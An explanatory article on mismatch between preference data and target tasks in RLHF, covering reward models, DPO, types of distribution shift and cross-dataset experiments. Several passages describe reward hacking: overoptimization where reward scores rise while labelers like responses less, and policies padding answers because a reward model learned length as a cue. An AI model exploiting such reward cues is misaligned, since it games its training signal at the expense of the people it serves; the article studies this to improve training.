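# Mismatch between preference data and the target task in RLHF

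## How preference data train a language model, and where the data come from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments of which of two responses is better. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or the quality of a summary. The judgments come from particular judges, who compare responses from particular models or people to a particular set of prompts. Developers often want to use the model for a task where the prompts, responses or judges differ. The *source* is the distribution the judgments came from, and the *target* is the distribution of the task the developers care about.

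*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes models that OpenAI trained to summarize posts from the discussion site Reddit. OpenAI hired labelers to compare pairs of summaries, and released 64,832 of these comparisons. About two thirds of the posts concerned relationships. The researchers then had the models summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without any training on news. Labelers rated the summaries from the larger model (6.7 billion parameters) almost as highly as those from a model of the same size trained on news summaries, even though the Reddit model's summaries were about half as long.

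### From comparisons to a trained model

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimizing the policy. The *policy* is the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes before training on preference data. Stiennon and colleagues started with a model already trained to predict text from the web and books, then trained it to reproduce Reddit users' summaries of their own posts. They kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) to limit the effect of length on human judgments.

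The researchers then sampled pairs of summaries for each post from the current model, earlier models, baselines, and sometimes the original poster. A labeler chose the better summary in each pair. A *comparison* consists of a prompt $x$, two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a judgment $b$ of which is better. The labelers had detailed instructions and regular feedback from the researchers, but they agreed with each other only 72% of the time on the training data.

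The reward model turns these choices into scores. It starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, with a new output layer that produces a single number $r(x,y)$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how scores relate to choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

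Equal scores give each response a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response 73%, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters $\phi$ to minimize

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma(m_\phi)\big], \qquad m_\phi = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the judge preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $m_\phi$ is the preferred response's lead in score. $D$ is the set of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, here over $D$.

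This loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding the same amount to all of a prompt's scores does not change it. Comparisons therefore do not determine whether a good answer to one prompt should score higher than a good answer to another. The loss is also averaged only over $D$. If $D$ contains no news articles, a reward model can be badly wrong about news summaries without increasing its training loss.

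Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to raise the scores:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, normally the fine-tuned model that training starts from. This stage takes the prompts $x$ from the dataset but no longer uses the judgments. The second term is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, so it grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual algorithm for optimizing this objective is proximal policy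 optimization (PPO).

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on. If the penalty is too weak, the result is overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while labelers like the responses less. Developers have disagreed about how strong the penalty should be. The OpenAI team set $\beta$ to 0.05 for its main runs. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used 0.001 and suspected that they could have dropped the penalty.

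The penalized objective uses responses from $\pi_\theta$, which changes throughout training, but the reward model was trained on pairs of responses from earlier models. This creates some mismatch even when the task stays the same. Both teams therefore gathered new judgments on newer models' responses, roughly once a week in Anthropic's final phase of collection.

### Training without a separate reward model

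Many of the experiments on mismatch skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The derivation is short. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical. But one can solve the equation for the reward:

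$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so the term cancels. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

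Here $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ replaces the reward model's score. It is high when the policy gives a response more probability than the reference model does.

Each DPO training step makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other, with a larger update when the policy currently ranks the pair incorrectly. The policy doesn't need to generate responses during training, so DPO takes little compute but depends heavily on the responses in the dataset.

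Ideally, the preference pairs come from the reference model, but people who reuse public data rarely have such pairs. The Reddit comparisons that Rafailov and colleagues used contained summaries from a different, similarly trained model. For their dialogue experiment, they did not know which model had written the responses, so they first fine-tuned their reference model on the preferred responses to narrow the gap between the two models.

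"Direct Preference Optimization" also reports its own version of the Reddit-to-news test, using a 6-billion-parameter model with GPT-4 as the judge. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summary to the human-written one about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. On news articles, the figures were 36% and 26%. The human-written summaries differ between the two datasets, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret. The ranking of the two methods is probably more reliable.

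Some training after pretraining does not need comparisons. When a program can check a response, for example by running code against a set of tests, developers can use the result as the reward. There is no such check for whether a summary is good or advice is tactful. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes preference-based optimization as a standard part of this later training, and names GPT-5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek-V3 as models that rely on it for helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. This description comes from a university group and does not specify how much each company relies on preference data.

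### Six sources of comparisons

Research on mismatch relies heavily on a few public datasets. TL;DR is OpenAI's set of Reddit comparisons, named after the label ("too long; didn't read") that Reddit users put on summaries of their own posts. HH-RLHF (for "helpful and harmless") comes from Bai and colleagues. Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) from Reddit threads. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 in place of human judges. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) provides comparisons for safety training, and *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) examines how judgments differ between people.

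| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the responses | Who judged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TL;DR comparisons | Reddit users, as posts | OpenAI models at various stages of training; some original posters | Labelers whom OpenAI hired and trained |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, in live chats | Anthropic models, mostly of 52 billion parameters | The same crowdworkers |
| SHP | Reddit users, in 18 topical forums | Other Reddit users | Reddit users, by voting |
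| UltraFeedback | Various authors, through six public datasets | Four models for each prompt, from a pool of 17 | GPT-4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Mostly language models | Alpaca models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | People and AI jointly |
| PRISM | 1,500 crowdworkers | Language models | The same crowdworkers |

Response length varies widely between preference datasets. According to Cui and colleagues, the average response has about 37 tokens in OpenAI's summarization data, 95 in Anthropic's helpfulness data and 305 in UltraFeedback. A reward model trained on the summarization data gets no training on responses several paragraphs long.

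Preference datasets record different kinds of judgments. For SHP, Ethayarajh and colleagues inferred a preference from Reddit votes whenever a later comment had a higher score than an earlier one, since the later comment had less time to gather votes. Nobody compared the two side by side. They warn that people voting independently might have chosen differently, because Reddit scores are public and a high score attracts more votes. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including truthfulness and helpfulness. GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models in the pool, so it sometimes graded its own answers.

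The human judges also had different instructions. OpenAI trained its labelers to agree with its researchers. Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers apply their own idea of helpfulness, and its researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* gives raters no guidelines on what makes a response good. It includes census-representative samples from the UK and the US, and links every rating to a profile of the rater.

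For the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and pick the *more* harmful response, and the conversation continued from there. This was a good way to explore bad behavior, but it made conversations drift toward harm, while those in the helpfulness half drifted toward better answers. The researchers came to believe that this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have users pick the better response instead.

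### Prompt shift, response shift and judgment shift

One way to organize these differences is to ask how a comparison comes about: someone supplies a prompt, one or more writers respond to it, and a judge chooses. The probability of a comparison factors in the same order:

$$p(x, y_1, y_2, b) = p(x)\; p(y_1, y_2 \mid x)\; p(b \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025) set out this decomposition in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*, which proposes importance-weighted DPO, a method that reweights the source comparisons. Each factor can differ between source and target.

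*Prompt shift* is a difference in $p(x)$. The comparisons come from questions about cooking, say, and the model will answer questions about cars.

*Response shift* is a difference in $p(y_1, y_2 \mid x)$. For the same question about a failed sauce, the judges compared two offhand comments from home cooks, but the developers need to rank two long, polished answers from a language model.

*Judgment shift* is a difference in $p(b \mid x, y_1, y_2)$. For example, when a hobbyist and a food-safety inspector compare the same two answers about canning vegetables, the hobbyist picks the simpler one and the inspector picks the one with the correct boiling time.

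Under judgment shift, the source judges give verdicts that are wrong for the target, and collecting more of them makes the model more confidently wrong. This differs from a shift in prompts or responses, where the same judges would have given the right verdicts on the new examples if anyone had asked them. PKU-SafeRLHF provides an example of judgment shift, because Ji and colleagues collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness on the same pairs of responses. Switching from one set to the other changes the judgments while keeping the prompts and responses fixed.

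*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the related argument that more data should reduce uncertainty about prompts and responses, but human preferences will stay noisy however many judgments one collects. This is reasonable for data from a single source, and for methods that keep refreshing their prompts and responses. But when a fixed source differs from the target, collecting more data from it doesn't correct the mismatch, because another 100,000 Reddit posts would still include no news articles.

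*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) divides shifts differently from the three-way split, distinguishing those at the level of groups, prompts and preferences. A change in the mix of groups can alter several of the three factors at once, for instance if new users ask different questions and want different answers.

In practice, shifts often occur together, and Lodkaew and colleagues designed their method so that it doesn't need to assume which factor has shifted. In OpenAI's news experiment, the prompts, the responses and the standard of judgment all differed from what the new task required or from what had been used before. The prompts changed from personal posts to journalism. The responses were too short for the new task. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, labelers had tended to prefer longer summaries, so the models had converged on the longest length that the Reddit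 task allowed, which was still only about half the usual length of the news summaries. Stiennon and colleagues also told labelers rating news summaries to put less weight on matching the intent of the original, and less weight on fluent sentences because the human-written summaries had started out as bullet points. The good ratings on news therefore reflect all three changes together, and the experiment doesn't show how the models would have coped with any one of them alone.

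## Why a reward model fitted to one source misjudges another

OpenAI's news experiment changed the prompts, the responses and the standard of judgment at once. Knowing what a reward model learns from its source data helps separate the effects of these changes.

### What the Bradley–Terry loss recovers

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work this out without assuming that judges have scores in their heads. They start from the rates at which judges prefer one response to another. For a given prompt and pair of responses, let $\omega$ be the probability that a judge in the source prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and let $q_r = \sigma(\Delta)$ be the probability that the scores imply, where $\Delta$ is the lead of $y_1$ over $y_2$ in score. The reward model's loss then splits into a constant and an average misfit:

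$$L(r) = C + \mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\omega\,\|\,q_r)\big]$$

The KL divergence compares the judges' actual preference rate with the rate that the scores imply, and it is zero only when the two match. $\tilde P$ is the frequency of each prompt and pair of responses in the source, regardless of which response won. So fitting finds the scores whose implied rates are closest to the judges' actual rates, averaged over the pairs that people compared.

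This formula separates the three shifts. Prompt shift and response shift change $\tilde P$, the weights in the average. Judgment shift changes $\omega$, the rates that the scores have to match.

The weights don't matter if training could produce a reward model that matches the judges on every pair, since that model has zero misfit under any weighting. Statisticians call a class of models *well specified* if it contains such a model and *misspecified* if it doesn't. The source also needs coverage, meaning that it contains the kinds of comparison that matter in the target, because a pair that never occurs doesn't constrain the scores. If the class is well specified, coverage is full and the judges stay the same, changing the mix of prompts or pairs does no harm given enough data. If the class is misspecified or coverage is incomplete, the mix can change which reward model training produces.

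A more general theorem covers limited data. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study prediction problems where the inputs differ between source and target but the right answers do not. For a large set of well-specified problems, they prove that ordinary fitting on the source is the best anyone can do for the target, up to a constant factor. Their worked cases include logistic regression, which is what fitting Bradley–Terry scores amounts to when the scores are linear in some features. The error in the target is roughly proportional to

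$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of source examples and $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely source and target examples pin down each parameter. The trace is large when the target depends on parameters that the source barely tests. For misspecified classes the guarantee disappears, and Ge and colleagues show that weighting the source examples can then be the better choice.

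### A reward model that sees only length

A small example makes the difference concrete. Suppose a reward model can see only which of two responses is longer. Judges prefer the longer response 80% of the time on open-ended prompts, such as requests for advice, and 20% of the time on factual ones. In the source, 90% of the prompts are open-ended, so the longer response wins

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

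of all comparisons. The best the model can do is give the longer response an advantage of $\ln(0.74/0.26) \approx 1.05$, which reproduces the 74%.

If only 10% of the target's prompts are open-ended, the longer response wins just $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 26\%$ of comparisons, even though the judges' preferences for each type of prompt are unchanged. The reward model still picks the longer response every time, so it agrees with only 26% of judgments, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

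A reward model that also takes the prompt type as input fits a separate advantage for the longer response on each type, $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ on open-ended prompts and $-1.39$ on factual ones. Neither value depends on how common each type is. This model matches 80% of judgments under both the source and target mixes, and it needs no correction.

The mix of prompts still affects how much data the better model needs. Only 1,000 of the 10,000 source comparisons involve factual prompts, which make up most of the target. The trace in Ge and colleagues' formula is therefore $0.1/0.9 + 0.9/0.1 \approx 9.1$, compared with 2 when source and target match, so the model needs about four and a half times as many comparisons to reach the same error. If the source had no factual prompts, the data would not determine the model's second number.

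Giving a reward model the prompt type does not help when the target's judges differ from the source's. For example, suppose the target has the same mix of prompts as the source, but its judges are busy readers. They prefer the longer response only 30% of the time on open-ended prompts and, as before, 20% of the time on factual ones. Both reward models favor the longer response on open-ended prompts, so they are usually wrong on those prompts.

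| What the reward model sees | Source | Target with 10% open-ended prompts | Target with busy judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length only | 74% | 26% | 29% |
| Length and prompt type | 80% | 80% | 35% |
| Best possible agreement | 80% | 80% | 71% |

Importance weights, which count each source example in proportion to how much more common it is in the target than in the source, would partly correct the middle column. They would change the length-only model's advantage from $1.05$ to $-1.05$, so it would pick the shorter response and agree with 74% of judgments, the highest agreement possible there for a model that does not use prompt type. The weights would not help in the last column, where the mix of prompts already matches the target.

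A developer who tested the length-only model on held-out source data would see 74% agreement and probably be satisfied, because *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) reports that reward models in practice often reach at most 60% to 75% on held-out comparisons. Those comparisons normally come from the same source as the training data, so a model can score well on them and still fail on the target task.

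Training the policy makes the mistake worse. Under the formula for the optimal policy, a reward advantage of 1.05 multiplies the odds of the longer response by $e^{1.05/\beta}$. This factor is about 2.8 with $\beta = 1$, but more than a billion with $\beta = 0.05$, the value in OpenAI's main summarization runs. The policy would then almost always choose the longer of two otherwise comparable answers, even on factual prompts, where four in five judgments favor the shorter one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) attributes verbosity to the same mechanism: detailed answers often win because terse ones leave out important qualifications, the reward model learns that length predicts preference, and the policy then pads its answers.

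Real reward models pick up cues like this too. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes one that learned to exploit surface cues when trained on Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, a public preference dataset. Those cues do predict the chosen response in that dataset, so using them lowers the training loss.

### Are large reward models misspecified?

One objection to the length example is that a real reward model reads the whole prompt and has billions of parameters. Ge and colleagues argue similarly that large modern models are expressive enough to make most settings approximately well specified. If so, developers should worry about coverage and who the judges are, and much less about the mix of data.

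Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, take the opposite view for DPO. The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompt-response combinations, so raising one response's probability changes others as well. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO then fits the true scores as closely as it can, weighting each pair by how often judges compared it.

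Their example has one prompt and three responses with true scores of 1, 2 and 0, so the second response is the best. The policy starts out giving all three the same probability, and has a single adjustable number. Turning it up favors the first response and disfavors the second by an equal amount, so the scores implied by the policy always have the form $(a, -a, 0)$. The true scores don't fit this pattern, and the best compromise depends on which pairs the judges saw:

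- If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, the fit matches their true difference of 1 by setting $a \approx 1$. The best response now ranks last.
- If nearly all comparisons are between the first and second, the fit has to match a difference of $-1$, which gives $a \approx -0.5$ and puts the best response on top.

The judges are identical in both cases, and the result holds even with unlimited, error-free data. Training with DPO on the first set of comparisons even lowers the policy's average score. Here a response shift causes harm within a single prompt. The example proves that such reversals can happen, but its policy has only one parameter and is much simpler than a language model, so it doesn't show how often they happen in practice. Gopalan and colleagues' modified method, AuxDPO, adds variables that give the fit more freedom. It agreed with held-out human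 preferences more often than DPO did, which is some evidence that the problem is real at scale.

Disagreement between judges causes misspecification that a bigger network can't remove. If two groups of judges each follow the Bradley–Terry model with different scores, their pooled judgments generally don't follow it with any scores. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with enough comparisons, DPO trained on the pooled data orders responses by their *normalized Borda count*, which is the probability that a random judge prefers the response to an alternative drawn from the dataset. A response's ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the dataset contains.

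Shirali and colleagues describe a case with two equally common groups. One group scores three responses 6, 1 and 4, and the other scores them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average, at 5. Even with complete coverage and infinite data, DPO favors the second response over the first when the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but favors the first when the third makes up 4%. The first two responses almost tie when judges compare them directly, with the second winning about 50.2% of the time, so a few more comparisons with the third response can change which one DPO favors. The first response beats the third more often than the second does (57% against 52%), so these comparisons favor the first.

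Near-ties are easy to reverse, so a typical ranking is less fragile than these numbers suggest. But Shirali and colleagues also found a reversal in survey data. They used 5,101 Americans' answers to a Pew Research Center question about buying an electric car to estimate scores for each political group, then computed which answer would rank first. Moving a fifth of the probability from some alternatives to others changed the winner.

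Pukdee and colleagues tested whether more data can compensate when no set of scores can represent the preferences. They built a synthetic problem with 16 items and added cycles to the judgments, which pushed the preferences toward A over B, B over C and C over A. As they increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted preference probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points without cycles and from 10.2 to 6.6 points with them. With cycles, the scores were converging on the best available compromise, and most of the remaining error was the gap between that compromise and the judges' preferences.

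Scores can represent a dataset's preferences exactly if, for a given prompt, the chosen and rejected responses look like independent draws from a "good" and a "bad" distribution. A dataset in which each chosen response is an edited version of the rejected one strongly violates this condition, and may need a model other than Bradley–Terry. Pukdee and colleagues admit that the condition is hard to check on ordinary text.

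The length example oversimplifies large reward models, but the same mechanism applies to them. The expressiveness that Ge and colleagues rely on can deal with overlooked features like prompt type, but it can't make one set of scores fit judges who disagree systematically.

### Margin and connectivity

Coverage comes in degrees, and Pukdee and colleagues measure it together with a second quantity that determines how much coverage a task needs.

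The *margin* of a pair is the difference between its two scores, $\Delta_r = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$. A reward model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the true margin. Close pairs therefore require more accurate estimates than pairs with a clear winner.

*Connectivity* compares how well the source and the target tell reward models apart. Take any two reward models $f$ and $g$ from the class $\mathcal{H}$ that training could produce. Measure how much they disagree about margins on source pairs, divide by how much they disagree on target pairs, and find the two models for which this ratio is smallest:

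$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g\in\mathcal{H}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\big]}$$

If $\lambda$ is zero or close to it, there are two reward models that look almost the same on the source but very different on the target, so we can't use the source data to choose between them. When source and target coincide, $\lambda$ is 1.

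In the length example, the reward model that takes the prompt type as an input has a connectivity of $0.1/0.9$, or about 0.11. The worst case is two models that agree on open-ended prompts but disagree on factual ones, which are rare in the source and common in the target. If the source has no factual prompts, connectivity falls to zero. The length-only model has a connectivity of 1, even though it is wrong about most of the target, because two length-only models that disagree on one type of prompt must disagree equally on the other. High connectivity therefore doesn't protect against misspecification. A more flexible class is more likely to contain the right reward model, but it also contains more pairs of models that can't be distinguished using source data.

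The term "connectivity" comes from a simpler setting where the model just stores one score for each response. In a graph of the comparisons, each response is a point, and a line joins any two responses that judges compared. If judges compared essays only with essays and poems only with poems, the graph has two separate pieces, its connectivity is zero, and the data can't determine whether any essay should rank above any poem.

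Margin and connectivity come together in a lower limit on accuracy. Let $r^*$ be the true scores and $\hat r$ the fitted reward model. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of target pairs that $\hat r$ ranks in the right order satisfies

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\hat r) \;\ge\; \sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr_{\text{target}}\big(|\Delta_{r^*}|\ge k\big) \;-\; \frac{c\cdot \mathrm{Comp}(\mathcal{H},\delta)}{k^2\,\lambda}\right]$$

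In words, accuracy is at least the share of target pairs with a clear winner, minus a penalty for estimation error. The terms work as follows:

- $k$ is the threshold for calling a winner clear. A low threshold admits more pairs but demands a more precise estimate, so the penalty grows as $1/k^2$. The supremum means that one may use whichever threshold gives the best guarantee.
- $\Pr(|\Delta_{r^*}|\ge k)$ is the share of target pairs whose true margin reaches the threshold.
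- $\mathrm{Comp}(\mathcal{H},\delta)$ is larger for more flexible classes and for guarantees that must hold with more certainty. For typical classes it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of comparisons $n$ grows.
- $\lambda$ is connectivity, and $c$ is a constant.

Because of the square root, keeping the same guarantee when connectivity halves requires four times as many comparisons. The result assumes that the source and target judges share the true scores $r^*$, and that the class contains them. Pukdee and colleagues also prove a version of the underlying error bound that doesn't require the class to contain $r^*$. In that version, the misfit on source pairs is also divided by $\lambda$, so a small $\lambda$ magnifies the harm from misspecification. Some other analyses replace $\lambda$ with a distance between the two distributions, such as the Wasserstein distance.

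The limit describes the worst case, so it is more useful for predicting whether accuracy will rise or fall than for predicting its value. Synthetic tests with the same 16 items support this. Pukdee and colleagues varied how they picked the rejected responses. Connectivity was about 4 when they picked almost at random, 0.03 when they nearly always picked terrible responses, and 0.006 when they nearly always picked excellent ones. It can exceed 1 when source pairs differ more than target pairs do. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing comparisons to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were wide enough for the ranking to be learnable.

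The poor result with terrible rejected responses matches a warning from Zhao. If every rejected response is obviously bad, a reward model may learn about format or refusals but not about subtle differences in truthfulness. A policy that has already learned to avoid obvious mistakes needs a reward model that can detect those subtle differences.

### Four sources and one test

Pukdee and colleagues then tested the idea on real preference data. They took 10,000 pairs each from HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, SHP and UltraFeedback, and trained a separate reward model on each set. Each reward model was a linear layer on top of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, which they kept frozen. All four reward models then ranked the same test pairs from UltraFeedback. The results are averages over five random seeds.

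| Source of the training pairs | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Training on the wrong source lowered performance by 4 to 8 percentage points. Pukdee and colleagues use connectivity and margin to explain how the four sources rank. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasize safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions, so these two have low connectivity and do worst despite their wide margins. SHP has the highest connectivity but the narrowest margins, and comes second.

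The order fits the theory but supports it only weakly. Two quantities can explain a ranking of four datasets fairly easily, and PKU-SafeRLHF is no less accurate than HH-RLHF despite having only a quarter of its connectivity. The margins in the table also aren't quite those in the theorem. The theorem uses the true scores of the target pairs, which are the same whichever dataset the reward model learned from. The table gives the margins each fitted model produced, which partly reflect how confident training made it.

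The connectivity figures are also not reliable as absolute measures of coverage, though they may still be useful for comparing datasets. UltraFeedback's connectivity to its own test set should be close to 1, since both come from the same collection, but the measured value is 0.0009, lower than SHP's. This is likely because connectivity for a linear layer depends on the single worst direction among thousands of dimensions, which is hard to estimate from a limited sample of pairs.

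The choice of judge for the test set is a larger complication. Pukdee and colleagues replaced UltraFeedback's original GPT-4 judgments with those of another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. All four models were tested against this same judge, but none had been trained on its judgments. The judges behind the four training sets also differed, ranging from crowdworkers to GPT-4. Judgment shift, which connectivity doesn't measure, may therefore account for some of the gap between any two rows.

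Some evidence suggests that the sources reward different things. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fitted simple linear preference models to HH-RLHF and SHP, using features described in plain language. For HH-RLHF, the features that most favored a response were educational content and a structure with clear, distinct sections. For SHP, the top feature was conveying surprise, and a playful, whimsical tone also ranked high. SHP's Reddit threads and HH-RLHF's chats with an AI model contain different kinds of responses, so the contrast could come from response shift as much as from the judges' tastes.

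Relabeling the four training sets with the same Skywork model would show how much of the gap comes from judgment shift. Any remaining difference in accuracy would have to come from the prompts and responses.

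## Prompts from another domain, task or language

A developer who can't collect new comparisons for a task relies on the old ones having taught the reward model something general. Some signs of a good response, such as addressing the question, being clear and not helping anyone cause harm, hardly depend on the subject. Domain knowledge is less likely to carry over. Comparisons of engineering answers don't train a reward model to spot an unsafe canning time, even if the underlying language model learned the right time in pretraining. Karouzos and colleagues treat a very similar case, moving from Reddit's AskEngineers forum to AskCulinary, as a mild shift because the format stays the same.

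Reward models also learn cues specific to one dataset, such as its house style, and some of these cues reverse in other datasets. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* that the longer response wins 59% of the time in Anthropic's helpfulness data but only 34% in RAIL, a set of comparisons based on criteria for responsible AI. A reward model that learned from the first dataset to pick the longer response would be wrong on about two thirds of the second.

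### Training on one dataset and testing on others

Le and colleagues measured how much such differences hurt performance in weak-to-strong training, where a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. This setup stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The study used three helpfulness datasets (Anthropic's, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer3, another set of human judgments) and three harmlessness datasets (Anthropic's, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). For each dataset, they trained a small teacher (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) on half of the training data with the original labels. The teacher then relabeled the other half, and an 8-billion-parameter student learned from the teacher's labels alone. They tested each student on held-out comparisons from its own dataset and on the other two datasets in the same category, which it had not been trained on.

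On its own dataset, the average student came within 1.0 percentage point of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the original labels. On the other datasets, it was 6.4 points less accurate than a model trained on the target's own labels. The teacher's mistakes explain little of that gap, because models trained on the original source labels still fell 5.2 points short. Changing the dataset therefore lowered accuracy over four times as much as replacing the original labels with those of a much smaller model.

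The tables give the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reward models trained on original labels. Because some test sets are easier than others, accuracies can be compared fairly only within each column.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic helpfulness | Tested on UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
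| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic harmlessness | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 72.5% | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | 89.3% | 81.2% |
| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

Across the Llama models and a matching set of Qwen models, training on one dataset and testing on another lowers scores by an average of 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. This fits the idea that signs of harm carry over between datasets more easily than a particular standard of helpfulness. But the harmlessness average combines large gains and large losses. Models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF lose about 9 points on the other two datasets, while models trained on those datasets beat them on PKU-SafeRLHF's test set by as much as 7 points, so the source that matches the target isn't always the best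 one to train on. Perhaps PKU-SafeRLHF's training pairs are noisier than its test pairs, though nobody has checked.

These figures don't isolate prompt shift, because the responses and the judges differ between the datasets too, as Le and colleagues acknowledge.

They suspected that training on one dataset overwrites useful features from pretraining. Their remedy, which they call ANCHOR, charges the student for moving its internal representations away from those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model. For each response, the charge is

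$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{Td}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|h_t - h_t^{0}\big\|^2$$

where $h_t$ is the vector of $d$ numbers that the student's last layer computes at the response's $t$-th token, $h_t^{0}$ is the frozen copy's vector, and $T$ is the number of tokens. Training adds this charge for both responses, multiplied by a small constant, to the usual loss.

Anchoring cut the average gap from 6.4 to 5.5 points by reducing the part due to the teacher's labels from 1.15 points to 0.23. The other 5.2 points come from models trained on original labels without an anchor, so the experiment doesn't show whether anchoring would help those models.

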